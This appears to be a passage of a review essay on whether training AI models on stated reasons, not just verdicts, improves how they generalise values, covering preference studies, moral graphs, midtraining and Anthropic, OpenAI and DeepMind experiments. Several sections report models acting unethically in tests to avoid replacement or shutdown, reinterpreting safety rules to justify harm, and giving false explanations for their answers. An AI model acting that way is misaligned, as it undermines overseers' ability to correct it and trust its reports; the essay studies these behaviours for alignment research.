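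Hwang and colleagues represent each movement of the arm as a vector φ and the stated reason, "the cube is larger", as a vector ψ. They then split φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

Training makes the preferred movement score higher than the other on φ∥ and the two score about equally on φ⊥. Colour should therefore have little influence, unless the program fails to distinguish it from size.

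When the researchers swapped the colours, a program trained without reasons identified the better movement 60% of the time for picking and 82% for placing. A program trained with reasons did so 82% and 94% of the time. A simpler method, which used the same reasons as an extra training signal but didn't separate out what they left unmentioned, achieved only 62% and 80%. So the benefit depended on having the program disregard whatever the reasons didn't mention.

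But a computer had generated the choices and the reasons, and every reason was true. A person might say she chose the cube for its size when she chose it because she likes red, and this method would teach the program to ignore color, the feature she cares about.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested reasons from real people. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries ranked four replies to questions on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. They then rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The researchers used these ratings to score new replies, and asked 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before, to rank the same replies.

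A person preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking better, ordering about three-quarters of the pairs the same way. Participants had stated their criteria after ranking the original replies, so some of the criteria were probably rationalisations. Still, the criteria predicted opinions about replies that these participants had never seen, which an excuse for one choice would be unlikely to do. To tell how much the criteria add, we would also need to know how well the original rankings alone predict these opinions.

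### Which value is wiser?

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to identify the values behind people's slogans. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate talk. She needs the restaurant to be open only for practical reasons, but she values the intimacy for its own sake. The distinction resembles Weber's contrast between instrumental and value-rational action.

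They asked 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and politics, how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4, a language model, interviewed each participant. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good the rule protects, or what the person had paid attention to when making a similar choice. It then wrote a "values card" for each person. One card might be about helping the girl make her own decision, and another about helping her find people with more life experience.

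Participants next compared pairs of cards. The researchers define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other there. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other or balance it with something else. GPT-4 wrote a story about somebody who moved from one value to the other, and participants voted on whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. The resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows is the moral graph.

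To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine. If people think that B is wiser than A and that C is wiser than B, the votes for B over A also count towards C. As more people took part, a card called "Informed Autonomy" rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. It was the most common card among participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one.

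About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had voted that a different value was wiser. But people's agreement with a card is weak evidence that it describes their reasons. In the Swedish experiment with the reversed questionnaire, most people accepted at least one opinion they had never expressed. GPT-4 is also good at writing things that people would like to be true of themselves.

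The votes have a similar weakness. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they accept that a convincing story might sway voters. One could test this by giving half the voters a story in which the same person's values change in the opposite direction. If those voters also thought she had become wiser, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's skill at writing persuasive stories.

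In 2024 the researchers did not know whether people would prefer a model trained on the moral graph. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord raised $5,550 for the next step, fine-tuning an openly available model. Edelman and colleagues presented the graph in 2025 as an early example of a thick model of value.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Reasons can also reveal differences between people and machines that don't show in their verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to seven language models and to people, three of whom judged each case. The three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the human majority's verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

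For some of the cases, people and models also chose their reasons from a list of moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, and could select more than one. The researchers measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the number of principles both selected by the number at least one selected. If one annotator selects harm and honesty and another selects harm and respect, the overlap is one third. For questions that allowed only one answer, the researchers measured how often two annotators agreed.

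| Grounds for the verdict | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday judgements | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles behind judgements of excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The overlap of 0.235 between the model's principles and people's is less alarming than it looks beside the 89% agreement on verdicts, because two people's principles overlapped by only 0.265. Most of the disagreement about principles therefore also exists between people, and a model could hardly match everyone.

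The models differed consistently from people when they judged excuses. In one case, a driver says he does not have to pay a toll because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, whereas all the models called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" 38% of the time, more than any other answer, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

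The difference could matter in a new case. Suppose the driver says he need not pay because he borrowed the car. Somebody who thinks it is irrelevant where he got the car will reject this excuse too, while somebody who was objecting to the theft has no such reason to reject it, since the driver has stolen nothing. But the models may only have used the label "morally wrong" more loosely, in which case they might judge the borrowed car exactly as people do. Machidon and colleagues warn that a model's stated grounds are not evidence of what produced its verdict. They also had only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

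### When the reason is false

Knowing someone's reasons creates a problem that a record of verdicts does not. Suppose Ruth supports the death penalty, and only because she thinks it deters murder. She gives each innocent life a weight of 1. She gives the execution of a prisoner a weight of −1.5, partly because he might be innocent. If she thinks that each execution prevents n more murders than life imprisonment would, its value to her is

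V = n − 1.5

Ruth believes that n is 2, so V is 0.5 and she supports executions. If executions actually deter no better than life imprisonment, then n is 0, V is −1.5, and by her own standards she should oppose them. A machine meant to act on her values could either copy her verdict or correct her belief about deterrence.

Copying Ruth's verdict seems to miss what she cares about, which is reducing murders. Similarly, people who perform a ritual to bring rain want rain, and a friend who knew that the ritual did not work would help them dig a well. If the machine copied Ruth's verdict, it would promote executions that she would consider pointless killings if she knew the facts. It might also keep promoting them after she had read the evidence and changed her mind.

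The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in the early 2000s that AI should follow "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" (quoted by Klingefjord and colleagues). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise suggest linking people's preferences to how they would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed.

What the machine should do also depends on its job. If it is conducting a poll, it must record that Ruth supports the death penalty, because that is her opinion. If it is advising her on how to vote in a referendum, it should tell her about the evidence. The difficult cases are those where it acts for her without consulting her, such as when it chooses which campaigns receive her donations.

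One danger of correcting her is paternalism. Economists and philosophers have proposed "laundering" preferences to remove the effects of mistakes, and Edelman and colleagues ask who decides what counts as full information. Researchers may disagree about deterrence, or the machine's makers may have political views of their own. If a government could have its opponents' premises corrected, it would have little need to persuade them. If a man keeps the Sabbath because he believes God commanded it, a machine built by atheists might classify his premise as a factual error and schedule work for him on Saturday.

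Many premises also mix facts with values. The participants in *CoVal* considered a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The criteria they rated highest were that the model should challenge the stereotype and warn of the legal risks. This gives only limited support for correcting Ruth, because the manager's mistake would harm other people, and some participants also wanted the model to use a neutral tone and not scold him.

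The other danger is that the stated reason may not be what caused the belief. We stipulated that Ruth's support rests on deterrence, but a machine would have only her word for it. Most supporters in Ellsworth and Ross's survey said they would keep their view even if there were no deterrent effect. Suppose only 30 out of 100 people who cite deterrence would change their minds on learning that it doesn't occur. A machine that corrected the premise without telling them would get 70 of them wrong, while one that copied their verdicts would get 30 wrong.

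Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' reply that reasons can justify a choice without causing it does not help here. If the machine acted on the only justification these 70 people had offered, it would oppose something they still support.

The machine can avoid much of this by asking Ruth whether she would still support the death penalty if it did not deter crime, or by showing her the evidence and asking for her opinion again. It can use her stated reason to choose which premise to change, and her new answer to test whether that reason mattered. She also keeps the final say. But people can be wrong about how they would react, and the students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment became surer of their views after reading mixed evidence. If Ruth keeps her opinion but can give no other reason for it, the machine still has to decide whether she has a value she cannot express or is just being stubborn.

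Sometimes it is too late to ask people for their reasons. Suppose Ruth dies and leaves €100,000 to campaign for the death penalty, and her trustee later learns that executions do not deter murder. If her will gives no reason, he can only follow the instruction or guess what she wanted it to achieve. If it says the money is for preventing murders, he has some grounds for asking a court to let him spend it on something that does prevent them.

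## Do AI models trained on reasons generalise better than models trained on examples?

If Ruth's will explains why she left the money, her trustee can apply that explanation to situations she never thought of. AI developers likewise cannot show a language model the right answer to every question it will be asked. If moral beliefs follow from systems of reasons, as Boudon held, a model that has learned the reasons should handle new cases better than one that has learned only the verdicts.

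Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining it learns to predict ordinary text, such as web pages and books. Fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants, and reinforcement learning usually follows. Developers can put reasons into these conversations. They can also add a stage before fine-tuning, called midtraining, in which the model learns from documents about how it should behave and why.

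### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, an Anthropic study, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on identical conversations about cheese. The assistant in these conversations preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. That preference could come from a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for cream cheese.

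Before the fine-tuning, one copy had learned from documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other from documents that attributed them to attachment to America. The researchers had a language model write these documents. One of the texts published with *Model Spec Midtraining* is a review of an organic Monterey Jack, written as if by Llama.

The two copies then generalised differently. The first tended to favour cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these wider preferences less strongly.

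The cheese conversations fitted several values equally well, as did the pollster's ten ordinary thefts. The documents showed which value was meant, but the models in the Deep Value Benchmark had no such documents.

But documents that praise American things might make a model more pro-American whether or not it ever learns about cheese. To show that the reasons changed what the model learned from the examples, the documents and the examples together must have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured this extra effect as

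T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose T is 0.40 with neither, 0.45 with examples only, 0.60 with documents only and 0.80 with both. The examples add 0.05 and the documents 0.20, but together they add 0.40, so the extra effect is 0.15.

Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models, testing two values in each, for twelve results. The extra effect was clearly above zero in six results, barely above zero in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Their Llama model showed an effect of 0.16 for America but none for affordability. They trained each version only once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. Still, documents don't seem to reliably determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples.

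### Explanations and safety

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In their tests, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can protect itself by acting unethically. The documents explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should not assume that its ends justify its means. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations that did not resemble the tests.

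| Model | Misbehaviour before this training | After examples with written reasoning | After documents and the same examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar figures, except that the last was 11%. For Qwen3, then, the documents may have worked little better than the examples. Li and colleagues found that the gap on Qwen3 also nearly closed when they used many more examples.

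The documents contained both instructions and the reasons for them, so these results do not isolate the effect of the reasons. Li and colleagues came closer with three specifications based on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split the rules into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced misbehaviour compared with the rules alone.

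Explanations did more than subrules to reduce how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules. We would expect this if the models had learned what the rules were for, since someone who knows a rule's purpose can tell when an interpretation defeats that purpose.

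### A few examples against many documents

A person with strong reasons for a moral belief should not give it up after seeing a few people act against it. Baines and colleagues tested whether midtraining makes models similarly robust. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. In midtraining, one model learned from documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out work fairly. It then learned from 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In later cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

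The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although its answers in conversation supported the charter about as much as before. Its choices also now depended on price, whereas the original model had kept to the charter even when that cost much more, rather like the absolutists who refused to trade away a sacred value.

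Those documents gave the dispatcher a motive to apply the charter exactly, but little reason to think the charter was good. Li and colleagues' safety documents did include reasons, and they gave some protection. When 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. With 20% contradictory examples, misbehaviour returned to its original level of 67%.

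### Teaching Claude why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put reasons into the example conversations. Most of their experiments on this used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that behaved unethically in 22% of their tests. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which wrongdoing would help the model achieve its goals or avoid shutdown.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new replies using extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and leaving final decisions to people, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in these replies, but it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values.

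| Fine-tuning data | Amount, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical deliberation | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data gives the best evidence of generalisation because it least resembled the tests. In it, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to give thoughtful advice. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never misbehaved on one of the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

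Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But their extra instructions probably changed the assistant's conduct as well as its explanations. In one reply, it went beyond refusing to cheat and planned to document an unfair decision openly and raise it through the proper channels. The advice data has the same problem. Misbehaviour was 19% without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, and about 1% with it, but the rewriting may have improved the advice itself. A cleaner comparison would train one model on the full replies and another on the same replies with only the explanations deleted.

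Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories that described admirable AIs and their reasons for acting. Misbehaviour in one test fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers are unsure whether the reasons were necessary, since any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

Outside ethics, explanations also seem to help. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that models trained with explanations did better on unfamiliar language tasks than models trained only on the correct labels.

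### When the effect does not spread

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less encouraging results. The researchers took three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, trained another on as many documents about AIs that chose badly, and gave the third neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

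On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good AIs above the one trained on documents about bad AIs. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs mostly behaved as well as the other, and on one benchmark it behaved better. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made AI misconduct a more prominent topic for the model.

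This is good evidence that stories about well-behaved AIs do not automatically improve a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence against teaching reasons, because the documents were fictional scenarios that did not explain a developer's principles. The researchers also did not follow the documents with examples of good behaviour, and Li and colleagues found that documents worked much less well without such examples.

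Good examples may be enough on their own. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, example conversations improved Gemini 3 Flash on all four safety tests. Synthetic documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts.

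A model can also learn the wrong lesson from examples. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and each of their examples was reasonable by itself. But the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied such side effects systematically in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained separate models on 49 of them, and measured how well each model then followed the other values when two values conflicted. A model that acted on a value in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards scored 0.5, because it had closed half of the gap to 100%.

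Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training a model on one value would affect the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Similarity in the models' internal activity while they applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible 0.89 or so. A developer who guesses from a list of values how they will affect one another is therefore likely to guess badly. But the models learned from examples of each value, not from arguments for it, so the study leaves open whether teaching the arguments would make the effects easier to predict.

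### Does the written reasoning guide the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning guides their conduct, it should help them act on the values they claim to have. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this with people's requests for advice. A model first rated whether the advice should encourage each of ten values, such as security or achievement. It then gave advice twice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice actually encouraged.

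| Model | Match when it answered directly | Match when it reasoned first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Random answers would have scored about 0.30, and a perfect match would have scored 1. In three of the four models, the match was slightly worse when the model reasoned before answering. Rewriting the final advice to fit the stated values improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did.

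The advice was not necessarily worse, however. A woman may say that security matters most and then, after thinking about her friend's situation, tell him to leave a safe job that is making him miserable. Rakshit and colleagues would count this as a mismatch, but she may have found a good reason to depart from what she first said. Rakshit and colleagues also prompted the models to reason rather than training them on reasons, so their results do not contradict those of Kutasov and colleagues.

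Written reasoning can affect a model's answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the reasoning of three open models as they answered questions such as who the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century were. Some sentences gave an absurd reason for leaving out Einstein, that the model hated humans, and others a more plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name. Across 50 questions of this kind, the expected answer (here, Einstein) normally appeared in more than 99% of lists, but in only 7% to 44% after the insertion, depending on the model and the type of reason.

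The researchers then asked the models why they had left the name out. The models gave the real reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was the absurd one, and in 14% to 71% when it was the plausible one. Otherwise they usually gave a false but more respectable reason, such as wanting to include a range of fields. This resembles how the people in Sweden defended opinions they had never given.

Even the effect on the answers may not show that the models responded to reasons, because each inserted sentence also told them to leave the name out. The two Qwen models left it out about as often when the reason was absurd as when it was plausible, and DeepSeek-R1 left it out more often when the reason was absurd. If the models had weighed the reasons, the plausible one should have had more influence.

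*Why2Speak* (2026) separates the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of its format in models that decide whether to step into a conversation. Disrupting the written reasoning often changed the decision, but partly because the usual format was missing. When the researchers compared partial reasoning with neutral filler text, the content had only a modest effect.

Moral language is also a poor guide to what a model will choose. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas and classified the models' explanations on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from fear of punishment to universal principles. Of the models' explanations, 86% fell in the top two of the six stages, compared with about 20% of people's. Explanations and choices broadly agreed, but some models used principles from the higher stages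 to defend choices that the researchers linked to lower ones. This mismatch is debatable because Kohlberg classified people by their arguments and thought that someone at any stage could defend either choice.

### Whose reasons does the model learn?

A model may also learn to recite a reason without adopting it. The Google DeepMind team found that early versions of their model could list the desired traits before reliably showing them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked a model what Claude thinks than when they asked what the model itself thinks. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader worried that a model that has already learned what it is might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and merely act to match it. One of the researchers replied that midtraining normally comes before a model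 learns that it is an assistant. But the researchers had made an exception for the safety tests, which used models that had already learned this.

Better behaviour in new situations is useful whether or not a model holds reasons as a person does, but it does not show that the model would respond if the reasons changed. If a woman prefers cream cheese only because it is cheap, she will switch to Brie when Brie becomes cheaper. A model that favours cheap cheese, cheap art and cheap transport may have learned that reason, or it may have learned to favour whatever people describe as affordable.

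These methods also work with whatever reasons the developer chooses. Li and colleagues could make a model thrifty or patriotic by changing the documents. Their safety documents drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about being replaced. Kutasov and colleagues used a constitution that Anthropic had written. These may be good choices, but they are not evidence of what the public values.

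Developers could instead base the documents on reasons given by members of the public, like those used in Grounded Constitutional AI. The model would then learn any rationalisations among them, perhaps including death penalty supporters' claim that it deters crime.
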